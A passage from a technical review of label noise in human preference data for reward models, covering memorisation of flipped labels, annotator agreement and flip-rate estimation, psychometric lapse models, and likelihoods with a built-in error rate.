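Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation pair by pair. They trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 and left out of five. They then compared the probability the model gave the recorded label with and without that pair in training. Pairs where users had a strong preference gained the most from being in the training data, but the model did not reliably identify such pairs when they were left out of training. It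 had apparently increased the margins on individual easy examples without learning what made them easy. For one of the two datasets, the training objective used preference strength directly, which could explain part of the effect, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found pairs that the model predicted well only after training on them. In one dataset, these were typically pairs where the user had chosen a very short answer, whereas the model had learned that longer answers are generally better. A flipped label on an obvious pair is also an exception to a rule the model has learned, so a model could memorise it in the same way. However, they did not add any flips, so this remains an inference.

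Flipped labels might even be among the first things a model memorises, because labels that contradict the model's predictions get the largest gradient weights. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers fitted those answers faster than the right ones early in training. The difference was larger when wrong answers were rarer. Arithmetic has an exact rule that makes every wrong answer stand out, so the effect may be weaker for preferences.

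A reward model can memorise wrong labels only if it has enough flexibility and training to treat flipped pairs differently from correct ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that ordinary training inherently forces a reward model to memorise noise, because the training loss splits into a part for true preferences and a part for wrong labels, and lowering the total means lowering both. This overstates the case, since a model that cannot tell flipped pairs from correct ones also minimises the total, at a finite margin and with every pair in the right order.

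One of Wu's results is a reason not to read too much into the e^m balance. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the 30 percent with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Reversing every label in a block is very different from an occasional error, because it systematically teaches the opposite preference for that kind of pair. Still, the balance describes how strongly one label affects the model at a given moment in training, and the total damage also depends on what the model learns from all the other pairs.

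### Attention slips in perception experiments

Psychologists who study perception knew about the compression problem long before anyone trained a chatbot on preferences. In a typical experiment, an observer picks which of two presentations contains a faint pattern. The researcher varies the pattern's strength and fits an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers, which rises from 50 percent (pure guessing) towards 100 percent. The slope of the curve measures how quickly performance improves as the pattern gets stronger.

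Observers sometimes blink or lose concentration, so they make a few mistakes even when the pattern is obvious. *The psychometric function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) shows how much one such mistake can distort a fitted curve, using an example with six pattern strengths and 50 trials at each. At the highest strength, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. This one answer out of 300 cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the curve has to rise to 100 percent, but leaves it almost unchanged, at 1.062, if the curve can level off slightly below 100 percent.

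The cause is the same as in preference models. A curve that predicts almost 100 percent gives a wrong answer almost no probability, so the curve has to become flatter to fit a wrong answer.

That example places the lapse at an unusually high strength, so Wichmann and Hill also ran 672,000 simulations of more ordinary experiments. They varied the pattern strengths, the number of trials (from 120 to 960) and the lapse rate (from 0 to 5 percent). Their lapse rate counts only wrong answers, so it corresponds to the flip rate. Curves that had to reach 100 percent underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent. This bias was largest when the experiment included easy trials, and it did not shrink with more data. Larger experiments therefore produced narrower confidence intervals around a biased estimate, and the true value often fell outside the 95 percent interval.

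When the curve could level off anywhere between 94 and 100 percent, the estimates were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. With 120 trials, the estimated slope tended to be slightly too steep. Fixing the lapse rate in advance worked only if the assumed rate was within about one percentage point of the true one. The lapse rate estimates were poor, because lapses are rare and only visible on easy trials, but including the lapse rate in the fit still corrected the slope. According to the documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, the method also needs trials at stimulus strengths where performance has nearly levelled off.

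The analogy with preference labels is mathematically close. Pattern strength corresponds to the true margin, and in both cases a constant error rate caps an S-shaped curve. More data does not remove the bias in preference labels either, because the three-answer example assumed unlimited labels. Easy cases are important in both settings because they distort the fit most and also reveal the errors.

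But perception researchers set the strength of each pattern and know which answer is correct. They collect many trials at each strength and fit a curve with only two or three parameters. A reward model has to infer the margins from the labels, usually with one label per pair, and it may have billions of parameters. The perception experiments therefore demonstrate compression but can't be used to study memorisation, because a curve with so few parameters cannot fit an individual wrong answer. They also have no equivalent of an annotator who sincerely prefers the other answer.

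Even in perception research, an accuracy ceiling below 100 percent may have causes other than random slips by people or animals. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* attributes such errors to subjects trying out the alternatives, and *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that the influence of earlier trials can produce a similar pattern. The first paper also counts an error as a lapse only if it would persist however strong the stimulus became. A mistake on the easiest trial in the experiment does not qualify, because that trial may still have been hard for the subject. By the same standard, an annotator's unexpected choice on a pair that looks obvious to a developer may reflect a difference the annotator could not see.

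## How often do annotators err, and can the rate be measured?

The flip rate is hard to measure because a dataset records what annotators chose, not what they meant to choose. Developers usually publish how often annotators agree with each other instead. Two people comparing the same answers often agree about 80 percent of the time when neither calls a tie. That agreement rate is compatible with a flip rate anywhere from zero to about 11 percent, and most preference datasets lack the data needed to narrow the range.

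### How often annotators agree

*TaP* (2025) presents a method for generating preference data automatically. To check the labels, the developers had people and language models judge the same 300 samples. Agreement was nearly 80 percent between people and over 90 percent between language models.

Agreement rates depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators compared research ideas from different AI systems. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time and picked opposite winners 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, only one of them called a tie. The agreement rate is 90 percent if those cases count as agreement and 44 percent if they do not.

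People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, rising to 74 percent when they had first called it much better and falling to 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may not be reversals. With so few comparisons, the margin of error on the 68 percent is about 11 points either way.

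Some developers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement we would expect if the annotators chose independently, each with their usual mix of answers. The correction can make a big difference. When two annotators checked 200 items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with memory, one accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the items, but C was also 99.5 percent, so kappa was zero.

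Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators grade each pair and measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar grades per pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even those differed widely, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with an average grade near zero. For the newer HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report 0.890 after similar filtering.

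This kind of filtering raises agreement almost automatically. If annotators had only two options and all of them tossed coins, any five answers would still include at least three that match. The effect is weaker with six grades, but the 0.890 still describes the cleaned dataset and is of little use for estimating how often annotators err.

### Where "20 to 40 percent noise" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often state that 20 to 40 percent of labels are wrong. A common source is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which collects noise rates from earlier work. Only one entry in its table is about human annotators. It gives a rate of 19 to 37 percent, which the paper attributes to crowd workers.

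That entry goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their 58 labellers, mostly graduate students whom they considered more skilled than average crowd workers, compared answers from six chatbots to 80 two-part questions. Two labellers agreed 81 percent of the time when ties were excluded and 63 percent when they were included. The 19 and 37 percent are 100 minus these rates, so they measure how often two people disagreed, with no correct answer to check either one against.

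The other entries in the table are for AI annotators and reward models, with rates from 15 to about 41 percent. These rates measure disagreement with a reference, often human labels that also contain errors.

Gao and colleagues call a label noisy if it contradicts the sign of the true margin. This definition also counts the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model as noise, as their simulations illustrate. They divided each margin between a reward model's scores by a number γ, then drew labels with the Bradley–Terry rule. A γ of 1 gives the standard rule. For summaries, a γ of 0.9 gave 20 percent noise and 1.25 gave 25 percent. For chatbot dialogues, 0.75 gave 25 percent and 1.06 gave 30 percent. An annotator who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would therefore have a "noise rate" of 20 to 25 percent on the summaries and 25 to 30 percent on the dialogues.

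Later papers repeat the range. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *ROPO* that many studies have observed noise of 20 to 40 percent, whether the annotators are people or language models, citing Gao and colleagues among others. Their analysis assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, but a count of disagreements does not measure that chance.

### From agreement to a flip rate

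Disagreement equals the error rate only if one of the two labellers never errs. Suppose instead that both prefer the same answer and each flips independently with probability ε. They agree if neither flips or both do, so

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2

An agreement rate of 75 percent therefore implies a flip rate of about 15 percent, not 25. The table applies the formula to the figures above.

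| Comparison | Agreement | Flip rate if flips explain all disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers, without ties (Zheng and colleagues) | 81% | 11% |
| Two annotators (*TaP*) | about 80% | 11% |
| Same person, one answer first called much better (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 74% | 15% |
| Same person, all repeated comparisons (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 20% |
| Same person, one answer first called slightly better (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 59% | 29% |

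These flip rates are probably too high, because close choices and differences in taste also cause disagreement. If annotators split evenly on a fifth of the pairs, an overall agreement of 75 percent implies a flip rate of about 10 percent on the rest. If they split evenly on half the pairs and always agree on the other half, overall agreement is 75 percent even if no one makes an error.

Zheng and colleagues roughly checked how many disagreements between labellers and GPT-4 were labeller mistakes by showing labellers GPT-4's reasoning when their choices differed. Labellers found the reasoning reasonable 75 percent of the time but were willing to change their choice only 34 percent of the time. Some may have been persuaded to change a sound choice, and others may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. Still, the result suggests that many disagreements are not mistakes.

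Errors that annotators share push the estimate in the opposite direction. If two annotators favour longer answers, they will agree even when both are wrong. High agreement between language models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Suppose 85 percent of the labels in a group of similar pairs favour the more detailed answer. Many combinations of margin and flip rate fit this equally well:

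| Flip rate | Preference before slips | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 94% | 2.7 |
| 15% | 100% | infinite |

More labels of the same kind would only make the 85 percent estimate more precise. Simulations avoid this problem because their designers set both numbers. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) gave each artificial annotator one setting for randomness that fades as the margin grows and another for a constant flip rate between 0 and 20 percent. With real annotators, we need extra data to tell the two kinds of noise apart.

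Repeated labels are one such source, because they show how much the size of the majority varies between pairs. For example, one dataset might have an 85 percent majority on every pair, while another has a 95 percent majority on half its pairs and 75 percent on the rest. With one label per pair, the two look identical. With five, annotators are unanimous on 44 percent of pairs in the first dataset and 51 percent in the second. But repeated labels alone do not reveal the flip rate, since a 95 percent majority could come from either a 5 percent flip rate or a true margin of 2.9.

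We can measure the flip rate on very easy pairs. As the true margin grows, contrary labels from close choices disappear, and the share of labels that are still contrary is the flip rate. We have to choose the easy pairs without looking at the labels we want to test. Otherwise we would tend to pick pairs that nobody happened to mislabel, and the estimate would be too low.

Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people, excluding ties, rose from 70 percent for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal ones. If people flipped 5 percent of their labels, they would agree with even a perfect judge at most 95 percent of the time, so these labellers probably erred less often than that.

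The other result comes from Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), who ran a public reward model on six datasets of human preferences in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They selected the 10 percent of pairs where the model's predictions were most certain. On these pairs, the predictions matched more than 90 percent of the human labels in most of the datasets. If the model was right about them, fewer than 10 percent of the labels on these pairs were flips in those datasets. The true rate could be lower, because some mismatches may be the model's own mistakes, or higher, if the model learned from some of the same labels or shares the annotators' biases.

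### Questions with a known answer

Liu and colleagues wanted such pairs to use as golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers that a company mixes in with ordinary ones to check its annotators. In one version of their model, an annotator either pays full attention or picks at random, so the share of wrong answers on golden questions is the flip rate.

They argue that golden questions need clear answers and should look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, they compared golden questions chosen by a reward model with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all their golden questions right were also more accurate on the other comparisons than those who made mistakes, and this gap was larger for the realistic golden questions than for the obvious checks.

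Estimating the flip rate precisely takes many golden answers. If the true rate is 5 percent, 100 answers give a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 9 percent. Getting within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers. A company can pool answers across annotators, but then it learns only the average rate.

Annotators may also be more careful if they recognise the golden questions, which would make the estimated error rate too low for other questions. The method works only for questions with a clear answer, so it gives little information about errors on difficult pairs. This limitation matters less because a constant flip rate distorts the fitted margins most on easy pairs.

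### Errors are not uniform

A single flip rate is a simplification. The three-day retest showed that annotators reverse themselves more often on close pairs. Choices also vary with the order of the answers, the annotator and the content.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second answer won 41.6 percent of comparisons and the first won 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may remember the later answer better, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order separately for each annotator would distinguish the two explanations.

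Individual habits differ more. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the experts who judged aesthetics each chose option A in 53 to 70 percent of comparisons. Some never called a tie, while one called a tie in about a quarter of comparisons. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, but gave zero to a reworded version. When the same annotator rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of pairs. The less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. If that difference carries over to comparisons, their errors would not cancel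 out as symmetric flips do. However, these are ratings of single items, so they don't provide a flip rate for comparisons.

AI judges make systematic errors. Zheng and colleagues gave three language models pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65 percent of the time and Claude-v1 only 24 percent. Inconsistent verdicts usually favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers also padded answers with reworded copies of lists the answers already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 9 percent.

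Those models date from 2023, but newer ones still have some of these problems. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders only 72 to 76 percent of the time when it judged the significance and clarity of research ideas, though it was more consistent on other criteria. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences researchers get from a language model also depend on how they phrase the question.

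Asking an AI judge the same question again will not reveal a stable bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer agrees with itself every time. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, describe such labels as a mixture:

P(recorded preference) = (1 − Σεᵢ)p* + Σεᵢpᵢ

Here p* is the preference the developer wants to learn, pᵢ is the preference that bias i would produce (always choosing the longer answer, for instance), and εᵢ is the share of labels that follow that bias. Afzali and colleagues need an additional dataset for each bias to separate the parts, so developers must already know which biases to look for. They created the biased labels in their experiments themselves, so the results don't show how common such labels are in practice.

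### Errors or minority preferences?

Treating every contrary label as an error can remove sincere disagreement from a preference model. Suppose 10 percent of annotators prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones. If a developer assumes a flip rate of 10 percent, the corrected preference for long answers is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.8, or 100 percent, which leaves no minority in the model. An assumed rate of 5 percent would shrink the minority from 10 to 5.6 percent.

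The 2025 paper *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* treats the share of annotators who prefer an answer as the quantity to learn. This preserves minority views, but it also counts annotators' mistakes as opinions. If annotators flipped 5 percent of their labels by mistake, an answer that everyone rejects would appear to have 5 percent support.

Developers can avoid both mistakes if they can measure slips separately from differences in values. The two leave different traces when the same person answers again:

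| Reason for a contrary label | Same annotator, asked again | Pairs with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually switches to the other answer | still happens |
| Close choice | could go either way | disappears |
| Different values | makes the same choice | mostly disappears |

If 10 percent of labels favour the short answer, two annotators agree 82 percent of the time, whether the cause is random slips or a tenth of annotators who consistently prefer the short answer. Asking the same annotator twice distinguishes the two causes, because annotators who slip agree with themselves 82 percent of the time and consistent annotators always do. If a 5 percent slip rate and a 10 percent minority occur together, annotators agree with themselves 90.5 percent of the time and with each other 76 percent of the time. We can calculate the slip rate and the size of the minority from these two figures.

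The calculation assumes that the choice is clear to each annotator and that they don't remember their earlier answer. The retest figure of 68 percent suggests that the first assumption often fails. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency does not prove that annotators understood the task. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every retest while answering a different question than the developer asked. The researchers doubt that adding parameters to a noise model can solve this, because developers should correct misreadings with better instructions but keep real differences in values in the data.

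To separate slips from values, developers need a dataset with an identifier for each annotator, several annotators per pair, and some pairs that the same person judges twice. The dataset also needs pairs with known answers to measure slips, an option to call a tie, and a random order of answers. With the identifiers, developers can estimate a flip rate for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the same person rarely judges an output twice in widely used preference datasets. Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but they suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help.

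## How does a likelihood with a built-in error rate work?

Developers can include an error rate in the formula that predicts the recorded label, even if they have to assume its value. The scores then need to reflect only what people prefer, because the error rate accounts for mistaken labels on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward models this way in 2017. A label that strongly contradicts such a model hardly affects it, but the method doesn't limit the scores.

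### The 10 percent assumption

Christiano and colleagues set the random-response rate, λ, at 10 percent, because raters can slip on any pair, however obvious. Their log loss uses the formula for recorded labels:

P(recorded label) = (1 − λ)σ(m) + λ/2

When λ is 10 percent, the predicted probability is 0.9σ(m) + 0.05, which always lies between 5 and 95 percent. The error rate affects only the reward model's training, because the agent learns from the model's scores, not its predicted labels.

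In the experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They picked the better clip, called it a tie, or said they could not compare the two. The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. The agent trained to earn more of this predicted reward while people labelled clips of its latest behaviour. People gave 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game.

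A network could easily memorise so few labels, and the Atari reward model looped continuously over the latest 3,000. Christiano and colleagues therefore used several other safeguards. They trained an ensemble of models on different random samples of the labels and averaged the results. For each model, they held out about 37 percent of the data and adjusted a weight penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread, so doubling every score would have made no difference to the agent. But rescaling cannot undo the uneven compression that label errors cause.

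The paper reports that these modifications helped in early experiments and analyses them in section 3.3. The tests in that section remove the ensemble, the weight penalty and several other parts of the method, but not the 10 percent assumption. They also all used simulated labels without mistakes, so removing the assumption there would have been a poor test of it. Its separate effect is therefore unknown.

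### How a contradicted label loses its pull

The derivative of the recorded probability with respect to the margin is (1 − λ)σ(m)σ(−m), where σ(−m) is the same as 1 − σ(m). Dividing by the probability itself gives the gradient weight:

(1 − λ)σ(m)σ(−m) / [(1 − λ)σ(m) + λ/2]

| Margin in favour of the recorded winner | Weight under plain Bradley–Terry | Weight with λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
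| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.04 |
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.0008 |

The built-in error rate only slightly reduces the weight of labels that agree with the model. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight of a label that contradicts the model rises to a maximum of 0.63 at a margin of about −1.5, then falls towards zero.

Bayes' rule explains the fall. The weight is the ordinary weight, 1 − σ(m), multiplied by

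(1 − λ)σ(m) / P(recorded label)

which is the probability that the annotator was paying attention, given the label. At a margin of −6, an attentive annotator would produce the label with a probability of 0.9 × 0.0025, or about 0.002. A random click would produce it with a probability of 0.05. The chance that the annotator was paying attention is therefore only about 4 percent, and the label keeps about 4 percent of its ordinary pull. Some later methods go further and give each label its own reliability.

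The loss from a single label also has an upper limit. Under plain Bradley–Terry, the loss on a contradicted label is about 6 at a margin of −6 and 10 at −10. With λ at 10 percent, it never exceeds −log 0.05, or 3.0.

### Recovering the true margins

With the right value of λ and enough labels, this likelihood undoes the compression. In the earlier example with three answers, no Bradley–Terry scores could fit the recorded preferences of 90.7, 90.7 and 94.8 percent. With this likelihood, the true margins of 3, 3 and 6 fit them exactly, because 0.9σ(3) + 0.05 is 0.907 and 0.9σ(6) + 0.05 is 0.948.

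Chowdhury and colleagues write down the same likelihood for DPO and show that label smoothing minimises an upper bound on its loss. They object that both losses are biased, because their average over random flips differs from the ordinary loss on clean labels. The likelihood's loss is biased in this sense, but the bias does not make the fitted scores wrong. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each recorded label matches its actual frequency, which happens at the true margin if λ is right.

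### Why the scores can still grow without limit

The formula caps the probability of the recorded label at 95 percent but does not cap the margin. Raising the margin still moves that probability closer to 95 percent, so on separable data the loss keeps falling as the scores grow.

The cap barely slows this growth. In the earlier calculation for one pair with one label, gradient descent took a training time of 103 to reach a preference probability of 99 percent. With λ at 10 percent, it takes 109. Reaching 99.9 percent took about 1,005 in the earlier calculation and takes about 1,061 with λ at 10 percent.

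The likelihood can even produce infinite margins where plain Bradley–Terry does not, because contrary labels hold the margin down and the error rate removes much of their effect. Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair with a true margin of 6, and 5 percent of the labels flip. Plain Bradley–Terry gives an infinite margin only if all 100 labels agree, which happens in about one in 200 such samples. With λ at 10 percent, the best-fitting margin is infinite whenever at least 95 labels agree, because random answers can account for the rest. That happens in about 58 percent of samples.

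Developers therefore still need a weight penalty or early stopping. In the one-pair example with a penalty of c = 0.01, the best margin is 3.3 with the error rate and 3.4 without it, so nearly all of the limit on the margin comes from the penalty.

### Older versions in statistics

Statisticians had met the same problem in yes-or-no data. In 1988 Copas proposed a regression model in which a small number of the recorded answers are wrong. Copas also noted that outlier-resistant fitting methods produce larger coefficients than ordinary maximum likelihood, and concluded that these estimates should be corrected by shrinking them. Preference estimates are inflated in a similar way when a model treats ordinary disagreement as error.

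Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, describe Copas's model in detail. It gives every answer the same flip rate, ε, so its formula is the random-response likelihood with λ = 2ε. They split the pull of each observation into two factors. One is the gap between the recorded answer and its predicted probability, and the other is a weight

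(1 − 2ε) / [(1 − ε + εe^(−m))(1 − ε + εe^m)]

This weight is small whenever the margin is large in either direction. Hung and colleagues criticise the model for reducing the weight of correct labels along with wrong ones, but the other factor largely makes up for this. Because the model never predicts more than 1 − ε, a gap remains between the prediction and the label even when the label is correct and the margin is very large. The product of the two factors is the gradient weight derived above, and at a margin of 6 a correct label keeps about 95 percent of its ordinary gradient weight.

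Their more serious criticism is that the estimates are sensitive to wrong assumptions about the error rate, which users rarely know. Their alternative gives less weight to labels that disagree with the fitted model, without assuming an error rate. It has its own constant, which sets how strongly to discount those labels, and higher values make the estimates less precise.

A reduced weight does not prove that a particular label is wrong. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) report Copas's view that likelihood analysis can at most provide a profile likelihood for each observation being an outlier. This compares the best fit that treats the observation as an error with the best fit that does not.

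Test designers use a similar curve, the four-parameter logistic model, to predict the chance that a student answers a question correctly. A lower limit above zero allows for lucky guesses by weak students, and an upper limit below 100 percent allows for slips by strong ones. Setting the limits to λ/2 and 1 − λ/2 gives the random-response formula. Test designers can fit separate limits for each question because many students answer it, whereas a preference pair usually has one label.

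### Choosing or learning the error rate

A wrong value of λ changes large margins the most. The table returns to the three answers, where the true value is 10 percent.

| Assumed λ | Margin fitted to a recorded preference of 90.7% | Margin fitted to a recorded preference of 94.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.28 | 2.90 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 3.52 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 15% | 3.85 | infinite |
| 20% | infinite | infinite |

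Only the correct λ makes the two smaller margins add up to the larger one. With λ at 5 percent, for instance, they sum to 5.1 instead of 3.52. A dataset that compares the same answers many times therefore contains information about the error rate, even if none of its questions have known answers.

Bootkrajang and Kabán (2013), in *Boosting in the presence of label noise*, learn the error rate together with the rest of the model. Their procedure, applied to comparisons with a single flip rate, repeats three steps:

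1. Use the current scores to work out the probability that each label was flipped. With ε at 5 percent, this is 5 percent at a margin of 0, 32 percent at −2.2 and 96 percent at −6.
2. Set the new flip rate to the average of these probabilities.
3. Refit the scores with the new rate.

Their version has two flip rates, one for each direction of error. A preference model could use one rate when the better answer appears first on the screen and the other when it appears second, which would capture a habit of clicking on one side. If developers randomise the order of the answers, this habit favours the better answer half the time, and a single λ is enough.

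Learning the rate this way fails if the model can fit every label. All the margins then become large and positive, so the estimated flip probabilities shrink towards zero, and so does the flip rate. On separable data, the joint likelihood is highest with infinite margins and a flip rate of zero, which is the plain Bradley–Terry fit that the method was supposed to replace.

Developers could instead compare several values of λ on held-out data, as Chowdhury and colleagues do with the flip rate. Bootkrajang and Kabán warn that cross-validation is unreliable when the held-out labels are noisy too. This seems too strict for uniform flips. A flip rate of 5 percent lowers the measured accuracy of an 80 percent accurate model to 77 percent and that of an 85 percent accurate model to 81.5 percent, so the better model still scores higher. Accuracy is a poor guide to λ because it ignores the size of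 the margins, but the log loss on the recorded labels does depend on λ. The warning matters more when errors follow a pattern. If annotators wrongly favour long answers, a model that does the same will score better on the held-out labels.

A constant error rate can also be the wrong correction. Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in binary choice models*, examined data in which the chance of an error can depend on the other variables. In their application, wrongly restricting that relationship increased the bias of every estimator they examined. In preference data, if slips occur only on close pairs, a model with a constant rate attributes some sincere minority choices on clearer pairs to careless clicking.

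### Early mistakes can lock in

The plain log loss is convex in the margin, meaning that its slope only gets flatter as the margin rises. For a model with a linear score, every local minimum is therefore also a global one. The random-response loss is not convex, because it levels off for strongly contradicted labels, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

In a small example with one feature, the winner has one unit more of the feature than the loser in six comparisons. In a seventh, the answers differ by ten units, and the one with less is mislabeled as the winner. The model has a single weight on the feature, starting at zero, and λ is 10 percent.

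The flipped label affects the weight most at first, because its answers differ so much. The weight settles at about −0.08, which contradicts all six correct labels and gives a total loss of 4.8. With a large positive weight, the model would fit those six and treat the seventh as a random answer, for a total loss of 3.3. Gradient descent with small steps reaches that solution only if the weight starts above about 0.4. Fitting plain Bradley–Terry first would not help here, because its best weight is also about −0.08.

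A confident early mistake also takes much longer to correct, because the likelihood weakens the effect of any label that strongly contradicts the model, even a correct one. Suppose the model has reached a margin of −6 on a pair and is then trained on a correct label. Gradient descent on that margin needs a training time of 7 to bring it back to zero under plain Bradley–Terry, and 30 with λ at 10 percent. From a margin of −10, the times are 11 and about 1,240.

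*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) discusses an earlier version of Bootkrajang and Kabán's model that was used to look for mislabelled samples among 62 colon tissues. It flagged seven of the nine samples that biologists had reason to suspect, with no false alarms, but its developers had to train it 20 times because of local optima.

Tibshirani also tested the model on a language task, using one crowd worker's labels of which words in Wikipedia articles were people's names. The dataset had about 224,000 examples and 394,000 features. The model scored 81.17 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and ordinary logistic regression scored 81.19. The crowd worker's errors were far from uniform, but the model had a separate error rate for each direction of mislabeling. Having more features than examples may have been a larger obstacle, since such a model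 can fit many wrong labels as if they were correct. Large preference models could face the same difficulty.

### Later use in preference-based reinforcement learning

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the 10 percent assumption when they added expert demonstrations to the method. They replaced the predicted preference P with 0.9P + 0.05 in the loss so that the model would "not overfit to possibly erroneous preferences". This helps if the model already predicts that the label is wrong. It helps much less when the margin is near zero, because a flipped label still produces 90 percent of its usual gradient and the model can still memorise it.

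There was a real risk that the reward model would memorise its labels. It trained on up to 6,800 labels for 500 rounds, with 6,250 batches of 16 pairs in each round, so each label was used more than 7,000 times on average. Besides the error rate, Ibarz and colleagues used a weight penalty, a penalty on large rewards, random noise in the images and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They do not report a run without the error rate, so its contribution is unknown here too.

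In the experiments with human annotators, the measured mistake rate was between 5 and 10 percent. A λ of 10 percent allows for flips on only 5 percent of labels, the bottom of that range. If the true flip rate is 10 percent, a pair with a true margin of 6 gets a fitted margin of 2.8 with this λ, compared with 2.2 under plain Bradley–Terry. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been deliberate. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, although the game's score does not.

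Ibarz and colleagues also added mistakes to simulated labels. Error rates of 5 to 10 percent had little effect in most of the nine games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Assuming an error rate in the loss therefore did not protect the method from label errors in every task.

The B-Pref benchmark by Lee and colleagues models label errors in its simulated annotator but not in the learner. The annotator skips a pair if neither clip earns enough reward and declares a tie if the totals are close. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with adjustable randomness, and then reverses the choice with probability ε. Another setting gives more weight to the end of each clip.

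The benchmark changes only one setting at a time, so its error-prone teacher has no Bradley–Terry randomness. The teacher's flip rate of 10 percent corresponds to a λ of 20 percent, twice what Christiano and colleagues assumed. With ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness and ε at 5 percent, the teacher would behave exactly as they assumed.

The learning algorithms in the benchmark use the plain Bradley–Terry loss, because Lee and colleagues chose not to give them information about the teacher's errors. Their poor results with this teacher therefore show that flipped labels do harm, but not whether an error-aware likelihood would help. Even with the correct λ of 20 percent, the best-fitting margin would be infinite for every pair, because the teacher prefers the better clip 90 percent of the time however close the two clips are. In practice the margin stays finite, because the network is designed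 to keep the reward at each moment between −1 and 1 and the clips have a fixed length.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of teacher in *RIME*, with flip rates of up to 30 percent. They compared their method, which filters out or reverses suspicious labels, with four other ways of handling noisy labels, none of which used a likelihood with a built-in error rate.

They also asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to judge a simulated robot's backflip attempts. Nearly 40 percent of the students' labels disagreed with an expert-written reward function. If all of these disagreements were random flips, λ would be close to 80 percent. But some probably came from close choices or different ideas of a good backflip, which a constant error rate does not describe. Cheng and colleagues say that researchers need to study how B-Pref's simulated errors differ from those of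 real people.

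## What do softened targets and corrected losses do with an assumed flip rate?

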